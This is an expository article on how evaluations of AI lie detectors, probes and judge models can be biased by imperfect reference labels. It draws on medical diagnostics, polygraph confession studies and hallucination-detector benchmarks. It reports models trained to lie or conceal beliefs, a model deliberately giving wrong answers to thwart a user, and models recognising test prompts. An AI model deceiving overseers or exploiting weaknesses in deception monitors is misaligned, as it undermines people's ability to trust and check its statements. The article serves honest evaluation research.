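# Blinding and independent ground truth in evaluations of AI honesty

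## How a label of honesty can depend on the test it is meant to check

Evaluations of AI honesty try to determine whether a language model asserts things that it has reason to treat as false. Researchers have built several kinds of tools to do this. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. A judge model is a second language model that grades the output of the first. In an audit, people or programs question a model to find out what it conceals. All of these tools make mistakes, and researchers usually count them by running the tool on statements already labeled honest or dishonest.

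The record can be wrong too. If researchers made it with the tool they are testing, or with another method that fails on the same statements, some of the tool's errors will match errors in the record and be counted as correct. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate new scans and blood tests, and they have worked out most of the theory.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) calls the tool being evaluated the index test and the record it is scored against the reference standard. This section uses plainer terms for honesty evaluations. The test under evaluation is the detector, judge, probe or audit whose accuracy researchers want to know. The reference label is the recorded verdict, "lie" or "honest", against which they score it. Ground truth is the actual state of affairs that the label should record. Many papers use "ground truth"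 for the label itself, which assumes that the label is correct. A 2024 reporting guideline for medical imaging dropped the phrase for this reason, according to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of dental AI.

### Falsity, belief and intent

Labelling a statement a lie can require establishing whether it is false, whether the speaker believed it, and whether the speaker meant to mislead, whereas labelling a scan requires establishing only whether the patient has a tumour.

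Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI model whether a certain kettle is in stock, and the model says it is. If the stock file wrongly lists the kettle as in stock, the reply is false but only a mistake. If the file lists the kettle as sold out, the reply contradicts what the model had every reason to believe. If that listing is wrong and one kettle is left on the shelf, the reply is true but still dishonest. A model could also mislead the customer with only true statements, for instance by answering that the kettle is very popular.

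Researchers use different definitions of dishonesty. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to find "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a comparison of four lie detectors, also defines lying without intent, though it points out that everyday usage usually requires it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to reach some outcome. A workable definition between these is that a lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker means others to take as true.

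Smith and colleagues looked at an early version of a dataset in which the user claims that the correct answer to a biology question would help build a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. The labelling rule counted a wrong letter as deceptive if the model answered correctly without the threat. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The rule didn't test for intent to mislead, so it could count these answers as deceptive even though a model that announces its lie is not trying to make anybody believe it.

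Belief is even harder to establish. Operationally, a language model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement. The conversation may contain clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool's output. The model may assert the statement once researchers remove the pressure from the prompt. Or the model may have done well in training where success required taking the statement as true.

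A label based on a model's usual answer can be wrong if the prompt changes what the model believes. Smith and colleagues used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, and they think the prompt probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer that would be labelled a lie if it were compared with Gemini's usual answer.

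Real datasets use observable substitutes for falsity, belief, and intent. The probes in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) were trained on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies. In this dataset, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered incorrectly on a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. The wrong answer stands for falsity, the model's other answers for belief, and the instruction for intent, and each of these substitutes can fail independently of the others.

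Researchers can check whether a model's statement is false against the outside world, but they can infer its beliefs and intent only from its other answers, written reasoning, activations and training. Lie detectors use much the same evidence. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model holds a belief contrary to what it said is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can already detect. Medical tests are easier to check because a pathologist can at least examine the tissue.

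### Scoring a test

Suppose researchers have 1,000 transcripts, each with one statement by a model. Of these statements, 200 are lies, and somebody knows for certain which ones. A lie detector flags 140 of the 200 lies and 80 of the 800 honest statements. Its sensitivity, the share of lies it flags, is 0.70. Its specificity, the share of honest statements it leaves unflagged, is 0.90.

Most detectors produce a score, and their sensitivity and specificity change when researchers move the threshold for a flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. On models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, one probe kept a median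 AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.52. The probe still ranked lies above honest statements much of the time, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary replies no longer separated them.

Cohen's kappa, the common measure of agreement between two labellers, counts only the agreement beyond what chance would give; 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study of 1,717 dental X-rays in which two blinded specialists disagreed on 22% of teeth, a kappa of 0.56. According to *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, when test and label both depend on unreliable expert readings, sensitivity and specificity come out too low unless researchers measure kappa and correct for it. Even a high kappa does not prove that the labels are correct, because two readers can agree closely about an X-ray that does not show the disease.

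### How the test gets into the label

The crudest form of dependence is *incorporation*, in which the test's result helps determine the label. A company might label a transcript a lie if either a human reviewer or the probe being tested flags it. The probe's specificity is then 1.00 however bad the probe is, because no transcript it flags can be labelled honest. In medicine, incorporation usually happens through someone's judgement. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can reveal a failing shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The label was the neurosurgeons' decision to replace the shunt, which they made after looking at the scans.

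A labeller who sees the test's result may lean towards it, even where no rule gives the result any weight. An annotator who opens a transcript under the heading "probable deception, 93%" will search it harder for a lie than a transcript without that heading, and so is more likely to find one. Radiologists call this diagnostic review bias.

In *selective verification*, the detector affects which transcripts reviewers label, not how they label them. In the example, reviewers check only the 220 transcripts that the detector flags and count the rest as honest. They find 140 lies and report a sensitivity of 1.00, even though the detector missed 60 others. If the researchers instead drop the unchecked transcripts, sensitivity is still 1.00 but specificity falls to zero, because the only honest statements left are the 80 false alarms. Polygraph studies that count only cases with a confession have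 a version of this problem.

In *shared error*, the test's result and the label tend to be wrong on the same items, even though researchers obtain them separately. For example, a judge model might check replies for lies while a second language model with similar training supplies the labels. If both models rate fluent, confident replies as sincere, they will miss the same fluent lies, and the judge's verdict on each one will count as correct.

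Cooney and colleagues report a case from their own work that combines shared sources with selection. They trained models to hide a belief and, to make sure the belief was present, discarded every transcript whose written reasoning gave no clear sign of it. One of their four detectors, a judge model that uses the same reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these models, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the other three. They attribute the judge's lead partly to this filter, which had removed the lies that leave no sign in the reasoning. Rankings are especially vulnerable to this problem. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one of them shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

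### What an imperfect label does to the score

Replacing perfect knowledge of the earlier 1,000 transcripts with a realistic label introduces errors. In this example, the label marks 160 of the 200 lies as lies (sensitivity 0.80) and 760 of the 800 honest statements as honest (specificity 0.95). The 40 missed lies and the 40 honest statements wrongly marked as lies cancel out, so the label gives the correct total of 200 lies, and checking that total would not reveal the errors.

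In the first case, the detector's errors and the label's errors are independent given the truth, so the detector is equally likely to flag a real lie whether or not its label is correct, and the same holds for honest statements. The detector then flags 70% of the 160 correctly labelled lies, which is 112, and 10% of the 40 honest statements mislabelled as lies, which is 4. It therefore flags 116 of the 200 statements labelled as lies, an apparent sensitivity of 0.58. It leaves unflagged 684 of the 760 correctly labelled honest statements and 12 of the 40 lies mislabelled as honest. These add up to 696 of the 800 statements labelled honest, an apparent specificity of 0.87.

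Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives the general formulas. Write $L$ for the number of lies, $H$ for the number of honest statements, $Se_T$ and $Sp_T$ for the test's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ for those of the reference label:

$$\text{apparent sensitivity}=\frac{L\,Se_R\,Se_T+H\,(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp_T)}{L\,Se_R+H\,(1-Sp_R)}$$

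$$\text{apparent specificity}=\frac{L\,(1-Se_R)(1-Se_T)+H\,Sp_R\,Sp_T}{L\,(1-Se_R)+H\,Sp_R}$$

The formulas hold only under conditional independence, which Sherwin considers reasonable where test and reference work by different mechanisms.

The first formula is a weighted average of the test's true sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, and the weights are the shares of labelled lies that are real and mistaken. In the example, four in five are real, so the apparent sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58. The distortion is much larger when lies are rare. With only 20 lies in 1,000 transcripts, the same label would correctly mark 16 of them but also mark 49 honest statements as lies, and the same detector would seem to catch only a quarter of all lies. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that even small errors in the reference can badly distort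 an accuracy figure, as they do here with a label that is right about 95% of honest statements. Label errors can also lower the AUROC. Against the original label, with 200 lies, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.90 would score 0.80.

If the errors overlap as much as the figures allow, all 40 lies that the label misses are among the 60 that the detector misses, and all 40 honest statements that the label wrongly marks as lies are among the 80 that the detector flags.

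| | Independent errors | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Real lies, labelled as lies and flagged | 112 | 140 |
| Honest statements, labelled as lies and flagged | 4 | 40 |
| Apparent sensitivity (out of 200 labelled lies) | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Honest statements, labelled honest and unflagged | 684 | 720 |
| Real lies, labelled honest and unflagged | 12 | 40 |
| Apparent specificity (out of 800 labelled honest) | 0.87 | 0.95 |

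The detector and the label are each equally accurate in both columns, which differ only in which transcripts the two get wrong. Kappa between them rises from 0.43 to 0.82, which would pass for a successful validation in a published paper. If their errors instead overlap as little as possible, the detector appears to have a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.85. An imperfect label can therefore put the detector's apparent sensitivity anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, when its true sensitivity is 0.70.

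A test can look more accurate than it is even when its errors only partly overlap with those of the reference it is checked against. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects half of the sick and has no false positives. If the errors are independent, a test with a true sensitivity of 80% also measures 80% against this reference. Its measured sensitivity rises to 96% if the errors have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick.

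Statisticians can invert the independence formulas to recover the true values from the apparent ones if they know how accurate the label is. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested two such corrections on simulated data in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. The better one was accurate when the errors of test and reference were independent, but both failed once those errors were clearly correlated. For the 1,000 transcripts, the better correction returns a sensitivity of 0.70 on the independent column, which is correct. On the overlap column it returns 1.13, which is detectable as an error because sensitivity cannot exceed 1. With half the extra overlap it returns 0.91, which is also wrong but plausible.

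### Who can be blind, and to what

Blinding means keeping from someone the information that could bias their part in the evaluation. Four parties come into question.

| Party | Part in the evaluation | What researchers can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Decides the reference label | The test's result, the experimental condition, which model or person wrote the reply, the hypothesis |
| Judge, human or model | Grades replies, often as the test under evaluation | The reference label, the condition, authorship, the hypothesis |
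| Investigator | Questions a model to find what it conceals | Whether the model has a planted trait and which one, what other teams have found |
| Tested model | Produces the statements | That this is a test, and what the test measures |

"Condition" here means, for example, whether the model was instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from each transcript before passing it to their judge model, so the judge could not see any such instructions. Assessors can also be blinded by the order of the work. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who interpreted a new kind of bladder scan before the patient had the conventional examination, so its result did not yet exist.

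The tested model is the hardest party to blind, since it must receive the test. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, and asked what job a person sending them would most likely have. AI safety or machine-learning researcher was a very common guess for these prompts, but not for prompts from real applications.

Blinding prevents the person assigning a label from being influenced by the test's result. A surgeon who has not seen the scan cannot use it in the diagnosis, and an annotator who has not seen the probe's score cannot be swayed by it. If a written rule makes the test's result part of the label, however, the rule has to change. Blinding also doesn't fix selective verification, because a reviewer who doesn't know the scores still receives only the flagged transcripts. The solution is to label every transcript, or to add a random sample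 of the unflagged ones and weight it to represent all of them.

Blinding does not remove shared error either, because no information passes between the test and the labeller for it to hide. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the label came from a human reading the same image that the AI had received. They found no study that described the AI's output being used in the human label, so the problem was not incorporation. Both the human and the AI miss a lesion that does not show on the X-ray. One family of commercial systems had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the labels came from people who had read the same X-rays. In another study, its sensitivity was 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that two specialists had read blind. The two studies also differed in size and design, so the label may not explain the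 whole drop.

The same holds for transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used judge models to filter the labels of their training data, then estimated that 0.74% were wrong by comparing them with the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5. The 0.74% leaves out any mistake that Claude Fable 5 shares with those judges, and hiding the judges' verdicts from Claude Fable 5 would not reveal it. A label is more useful if it comes from information that the test never had, such as a fact that researchers looked up elsewhere or an objective that they trained into the model themselves. Such a label can still be wrong. Even the three-dimensional dental scans miss about a tenth of the disease, but there is less reason to expect them to miss the same cases as the X-ray.

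## Polygraph studies that used confessions as proof

Police have tested suspects with the polygraph since around the 1930s, and researchers still disagree about how often it is right. The machine records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. In the most common format, the comparison question test, some questions are about the crime and others are about vaguer misdeeds that almost everyone lies about or feels unsure of. A guilty suspect should react more strongly to the questions about the crime, and an innocent one to the others. The examiner then calls the result deceptive, truthful or inconclusive.

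In a laboratory, researchers know who is lying because they assign the roles, but in a real investigation only the suspect and any accomplices know, so researchers need later proof. Most have used a confession, either from the suspect or from someone else whose confession clears the suspect. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, defend the polygraph's accuracy but concede that confessions were generally used to establish guilt in the 50 sets of field results they collected.

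Using confessions to label polygraph results leads to selective verification, even though a confession comes from the one person who knows the truth. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002) explain in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* that, in standard practice, examiners interrogate only the people who fail. A guilty suspect who passes goes home, and unless other evidence turns up, nobody learns that the test was wrong.

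### A coin flip with a perfect record

Suppose examiners give 200 suspects, 100 of them guilty, a polygraph test that works no better than a coin flip. Fifty guilty and 50 innocent suspects fail. Police question only those who failed, and 25 of the guilty confess. A researcher later collects every file in which a confession proved the suspect's guilt, and all 25 contain a failed test. This sample leaves out the 50 guilty suspects who passed and the 25 who failed but didn't confess, so the test's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 50%.

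In 1991, the psychologist William Iacono published a version of this argument that also covers innocent suspects. Honts and Thurber reprint and attack it in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). Iacono imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and again a test that does no better than chance. Police test the guilty suspect first in half of the cases. If the first suspect fails, they don't test the second. One in five of the guilty suspects who fail then confesses, and nobody else does.

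On these assumptions, 300 guilty suspects fail, 200 tested first and 100 tested second, and 60 of them confess. In 20 of those 60 cases, police had already tested the innocent suspect, who must have passed because police stop testing after a failure. The confessions therefore verify 60 failed tests of guilty suspects and 20 passed tests of innocent ones, so the coin flip looks perfectly accurate for both groups. When an innocent suspect fails first, police never test the guilty one, nobody confesses, and the mistake stays hidden. Iacono thought examiners' own experience misleads them in the same way, because an examiner who learns the truth mainly through confessions "will accumulate a personal record of almost unblemished accuracy".

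The bias occurs even when the test works to some degree. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of the evidence, gives a milder example with 300 guilty suspects. Of these, 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail (60 people) and 10% of those who pass (10 people). If the other 230 cases stay unresolved, a study of confessed cases will put the test's sensitivity at 86% (60 of 70), when the true figure is 67% (200 of 300).

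The general rule is simple in terms of odds. Write $Se$ for the true sensitivity and $k$ for how many times likelier a guilty suspect is to enter the verified files after failing than after passing. Then

$$\frac{\text{apparent sensitivity}}{1-\text{apparent sensitivity}}=k\,\frac{Se}{1-Se}$$

In the Council's example, the true odds are 2 to 1 and $k$ is 3, so the apparent odds are 6 to 1, an apparent sensitivity of 86%. A true sensitivity of 80% would appear as 92%. In the coin-flip example, nobody who passes enters the files, so $k$ is infinite and any test that catches at least one liar will score 100%. If $k$ is 1, using confessions as proof does not bias the estimate. Much of the disagreement among polygraph researchers is in effect about how large $k$ is in real police work.

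### Field studies and blind rescoring

The National Research Council's committee found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy and judged that 57 met minimal scientific standards and had usable data. Only seven of these were field studies, with 582 tests in total. Their median accuracy index (AUROC) was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the laboratory studies. The committee considered the two figures statistically indistinguishable and thought that both probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations. The field studies generally did not record whether a suspect confessed as a direct result of failing, or how far a failed test had redirected the investigation towards the evidence that later settled the case. Such redirection can affect which cases enter a study even when nobody confesses.

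All seven field studies had to have examiners score the charts without information about the truth. In blind rescoring, someone who doesn't know how the case ended rereads the recorded charts, but the selection of files doesn't change. In the coin-flip example, the blind scorer would receive the same 25 charts, all of which the first examiner had already judged deceptive. Suppose those charts are pure noise, but two trained readers see the same pattern in them nine times out of ten. The blind scorer will call about 90% of the files deceptive, and the study will report a sensitivity near 90%, which measures how well the two readers agree. The charts of the 50 guilty suspects who passed would lower that figure, but the study doesn't include them.

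Rescoring also cannot undo what happened during the test. Field examiners usually know something about the case beforehand, and the National Research Council warns that their expectations can affect how they conduct the examination, which in turn can affect the physical reactions on the chart. A second reader then scores reactions that the first examiner's suspicion may have helped produce.

In a field study published in 1991, Patrick and Iacono tried to establish guilt and innocence more reliably. According to a summary by Krapohl and colleagues, they reviewed the evidence in 402 possible police cases from Vancouver and kept the 89 in which they considered the truth as certain as it could be. These involved 52 guilty suspects and 37 innocent ones. They found that the police examiners had been much more lenient in confirming their own results. One examiner counted a failed test as confirmed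 after the suspect admitted to a different crime from the one the questions covered.

Blind scorers correctly classified 98% of the guilty suspects in this sample, but did little better than chance on the innocent ones. The original examiners, who knew the facts of each case, had done far better. Strongly deceptive charts also tended to go with confessions, as one would expect if confessions select the easy cases. But the 98% doesn't prove that the guilty cases were easy, because a test that accuses nearly everyone would also catch nearly all of the guilty. Krapohl and colleagues suggest that the Vancouver police may have chosen such a threshold deliberately, to avoid dropping a guilty person from the list of suspects.

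Even careful file reviews leave some labels open to dispute. One Vancouver suspect failed on the question of whether he had stolen a diamond ring, then admitted that his brother had stolen it and that he had sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the failed test as a false alarm, since he was not the thief. Charles Honts, a polygraph researcher, objected that the man had intended to deceive about the theft and that the test had detected this. Both sides accepted the same facts about the theft, so their dispute was over what the test was supposed to detect.

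### The defenders' reply

Honts and Thurber argue that Iacono's assumptions almost never hold. They say that they know of no study in which the comparison question test performed at chance, that real cases rarely have exactly two suspects, and that police have sources of evidence other than the polygraph. Krapohl and colleagues add that examiners in the United States seldom decide whom to test, and that investigators who suspect several culprits will keep testing after one person fails. These are reasonable objections to treating the thought experiment as a description of police work, but they don't apply to the Council's version, which assumes only that guilty people confess more often after failing than after passing.

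A better reply is to test for the bias directly. If confessions select the clearest cases, guilty people who confess should have more deceptive charts than guilty people who don't. Several researchers have made versions of this comparison. In 1977 Frank Horvath had ten police examiners blindly score 112 charts, half of them from cases verified by confession, and found no difference between their decisions on the verified charts and on the rest. In 1988 David Raskin and colleagues found that scores in Secret Service cases were about 20% more deceptive when the suspect had confessed than when the examiner's verdict of deception was unconfirmed. Krapohl and colleagues call this difference trivial because the unconfirmed charts were still far past the threshold for a deceptive verdict. But all of Raskin's unconfirmed suspects had also failed the test, so the comparison could not show how many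 guilty people had passed.

Krapohl and two colleagues ran a stronger comparison. Two of the three worked at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, and the third had headed the FBI's polygraph unit. They searched US Army criminal investigations for cases in which something other than a confession had established guilt, such as a urine test, a surveillance tape or stolen property that the suspect had led investigators to. They found 61 such cases and compared them with those of 177 suspects who had confessed. A computer scored all the charts, so no examiner's expectations could affect the reading. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly. The study's significance tests imply that the computer caught 135 of the 177 confessors (76%) and 47 of the other 61 suspects (77%), with inconclusive results counted as misses.

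This is evidence against a large bias. In the Council's example, the corresponding figures would be 86% among those who confessed and 61% among those who didn't, a gap that samples of this size should have revealed. But investigators may have found the evidence against some of the 61 suspects because a failed test made them keep looking, in which case a guilty soldier who passed would be missing from both groups. Also, the computer's verdicts matched those of human blind scorers only 69% of the time in earlier work. The original examiner's verdict decided who was interrogated, so the computer's scores may not reflect all of the resulting selection. The authors limit their conclusion to agencies that work like the Army's, which questioned suspects days before the test and collected other evidence alongside it. They found only 16 innocent suspects who met their criteria, too few to say much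 about false alarms.

### Field designs that do not wait for a confession

One alternative is to test pairs of people whose accounts contradict each other, so that exactly one of them must be lying. In the simplest version, each test is right with probability $p$, independently of the other, and always gives a definite verdict. Both people then receive the same verdict with probability $2p(1-p)$. If that happens in 32% of pairs, the researcher can estimate that $p$ is 0.8 without learning who lied in any pair. (A test that was right only 20% of the time would fit equally well, but that is easy to rule out on other grounds.) This estimate depends on the two results being independent. An examiner who has just seen one person fail will expect the other to pass, and if that expectation affects the second result, the two verdicts will differ more often and the test will look more accurate than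 it is.

Honts and colleagues found two field studies that used paired testing, by Ginton in 2013 and by Mao and colleagues in 2014. They measured accuracy by the correlation between a person's actual guilt or innocence and the three possible verdicts, where 1 would be perfect. The average across field studies was 0.71, and the paired studies scored 0.80 and 0.72. If confessions had greatly inflated the other results, the paired studies should have scored lower. Two studies are weak evidence, though, and Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the method is in dispute. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), maintain that the Council's conclusions still hold: the test does better than chance, but its error rate is unknown.

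David Lykken, another critic, proposed a more direct solution. The FBI would test suspects as usual but set the results aside and not interrogate anyone based on them. Later, a panel would try to establish the truth from all the other evidence, and researchers would compare its findings with blind scorings of the charts. This would move $k$ towards 1, because the result could not influence who confessed or where investigators looked. Krapohl and colleagues reply that the FBI will not ignore one of its tools while it has serious crimes to solve.

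The National Research Council suggested some cheaper steps. Examiners could log whether each admission came before, during or after the test, and whether they had just told the suspect that the chart showed deception. Agencies could also send trained actors through real examinations as job applicants, with some instructed to lie. In another proposal, the examiner would see a different person's chart while the machine stored the real one. The council's committee found no field experiments in the literature on polygraph accuracy.

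### What medical checklists ask

Doctors face the same problem when they order a biopsy because a test was positive, then use the biopsy to confirm the test. Medical reviewers now check for this with QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), a list of 14 questions about how a study was run. It gives no overall score because one serious fault can ruin an otherwise good study. A later version, QUADAS-2, groups possible faults into four areas: the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study.

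In *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, Kane (2013) applied the 14 questions to three studies of police drug recognition experts. These are American officers trained to examine drivers and give an opinion on whether a drug has impaired them and which type it was. Prosecutors commonly cite the three studies as proof that these opinions are accurate. In Bigelow's 1985 laboratory study, officers examined volunteers who had taken known doses. In 1986 Compton studied drivers arrested in Los Angeles, and Adler later studied drivers arrested in Arizona. Five of the questions concern blinding, incorporation and selective verification, and Kane answered them as follows.

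| Question, shortened | Bigelow | Compton | Adler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did everyone, or a random sample, receive the reference test? | Yes | No | No |
| Did everyone receive the same reference test, whatever the first result? | Yes | No | No |
| Was the reference independent of the test under evaluation? | No | No | No |
| Did examiners interpret the test without knowing the reference result? | No | No | No |
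| Did assessors interpret the reference without knowing the test result? | Yes | No | No |

The first row has the same problem as the confession studies. In the two field studies, laboratories rarely tested a driver's blood or urine unless the officer had decided that the driver was on drugs, so an impaired driver whom the officer cleared would not count as a miss. Compton reported that officers were right 94% of the time when they said a driver was on drugs. But they had said this about all 173 drivers in the sample, and 162 of those drivers, or 94%, had drugs in their bodies. Kane points out that an officer who tossed a coin would, on average, have been right in 94% of the cases where it came up "drugs".

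In these studies, confessions could influence the officers' predictions rather than the laboratory results used to check them. Officers were allowed to question and search drivers, and Adler recorded 434 admissions of drug use against 682 drug predictions. As many as 64% of the predictions may therefore have followed an admission. An officer who has just heard a driver admit to smoking marijuana can predict the laboratory result without examining the driver's pupils.

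The incorporation is in the third row, where the roadside sobriety test serves as both the test and the reference. An officer's evaluation starts with this test, in which the driver performs set physical tasks, and counts failure as proof of impairment. The officer then rules out alcohol and illness and names a type of drug. If the laboratory finds that drug, the match is taken to confirm that the driver was impaired, but it shows only that the driver took the drug, which can stay in the body for hours or days after its effects have worn off. The sobriety test is still the only evidence of impairment, and none of the three studies estimated how often sober people fail it.

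Kane was the only reviewer, and some of his answers are severe. Bigelow's reference was the record of each dose, which no sobriety test could alter, so the "No" in the third row applies only to the claim that the volunteers were impaired. In the fourth row, Kane accepts that Compton's and Adler's officers gave their opinions before the laboratory results came back. He objects to how the studies scored those opinions, because an officer who named one drug correctly and two wrongly could count as a success. Blinding the officers to the laboratory results did not address the sobriety test's double role. Checking their opinions about impairment required a separate measure of it, such as how well each person could drive, and none of the three studies had one.

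## Hallucination detectors and automatic checks of fact

Whether a statement is false is the easiest part of an honesty label to check, because the evidence usually lies outside the model. But researchers who evaluate hallucination detectors seldom look up the facts themselves, because they have thousands of answers to label. They use a program instead, and it can mislabel the same answers that the detector gets wrong.

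A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. It isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may well believe it. But anyone who tests a lie detector on factual questions also has to label which answers are false, and any mistakes in those labels will carry over into the results.

### Labels made by comparing words

In the usual experiment, a model answers questions from a public dataset that includes a short reference answer for each. A program compares the model's answers with the reference answers and labels each one correct or wrong. The detector rates the same answers without access to the reference answers, often by estimating the model's uncertainty. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities the model assigned to each word of its answer and flags the answer as a possible hallucination if the product is low.

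A popular labelling program, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It calculates the share of the answer's words (precision) and of the reference's words (recall) in that sequence, then takes their harmonic mean, called F1. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1, but precision is only 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. Researchers commonly label answers that score below 0.3 or 0.5 as hallucinations, so either threshold would mislabel this correct answer. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, which falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words.

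In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that most references in the datasets they examined were similarly short, with only one or two words. Extra words also lower the product of probabilities, since each probability is below 1. The detector is therefore more likely to flag long answers, and ROUGE-L marks them as wrong for an unrelated reason. Neither program sees the other's result, so this is shared error.

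### A detector that only measures length

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, 100 long and 100 short, and half of each group is wrong. The labelling program marks 80 of the long answers and 20 of the short ones as wrong. A detector that flags every long answer has no skill, since it catches 50 of the 100 wrong answers and also flags 50 of the 100 correct ones. When scored against the labels, however, it catches 80 of the 100 answers marked wrong and does not flag 80 of the 100 marked correct, so its sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 0.80.

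This can happen even when most of the labels are correct. In the best case, the 80 long answers marked wrong include all 50 long answers that are wrong, and the 20 short answers marked wrong really are wrong. The labels are then correct for 140 of the 200 answers. A perfect detector, which flags only the 100 wrong answers, would score 0.70 against these labels and rank below the detector that measures length.

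Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when label errors can change a ranking in this way. Let $p$ be the share of answers labelled correct that are correct, and $q$ the share labelled wrong that are wrong. If the label's errors are independent of the detector's score given the truth, their result simplifies to

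$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)(p+q-1)$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would have a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both values fall, but the ranking stays the same. If the label's errors are correlated with a detector's scores, its measured AUROC rises or falls by an amount specific to that detector, which can change the ranking.

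### What happened with real detectors

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods on four language models and four sets of questions, and labelled the answers in seven ways. They told the models to reply in a complete sentence. Detectors that only measured an answer's length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or similar text-matching methods, but came last when the labels came from a judge model that compared each answer with the reference.

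The researchers had four people assess each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust, and the judge models agreed with them best. But the researchers told the annotators to ignore their own knowledge and not to look anything up. The annotators decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer, so neither they nor the judge models would have noticed if the reference was false.

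Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-L labels with a judge model's labels on three sets of questions. One detector, Eigenscore, samples several answers and measures how much the model's activations vary between them. On one set of questions answered by Mistral-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.873 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.669 with the judge's. Eigenscore's scores for that model had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length. Perplexity, a detector based on the average probability of each word, had the largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure; dividing by the higher figure gives 31%. Not every detector scored higher with ROUGE-L labels, and on another set of questions perplexity's AUROC for a Llama model rose from 0.733 to 0.789 with the judge's.

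Janiak and colleagues also duplicated sentences in the answers, which added length but no information. After four repetitions, an AUROC measured with ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Their results for length itself are harder to interpret. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, higher than perplexity and Eigenscore, whereas Santilli and colleagues had found that length did worst with such labels. Janiak and colleagues' judge may have been biased against long answers, but length can also be real evidence of error, because an answer with more claims has more chances to get one wrong. In one dataset in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

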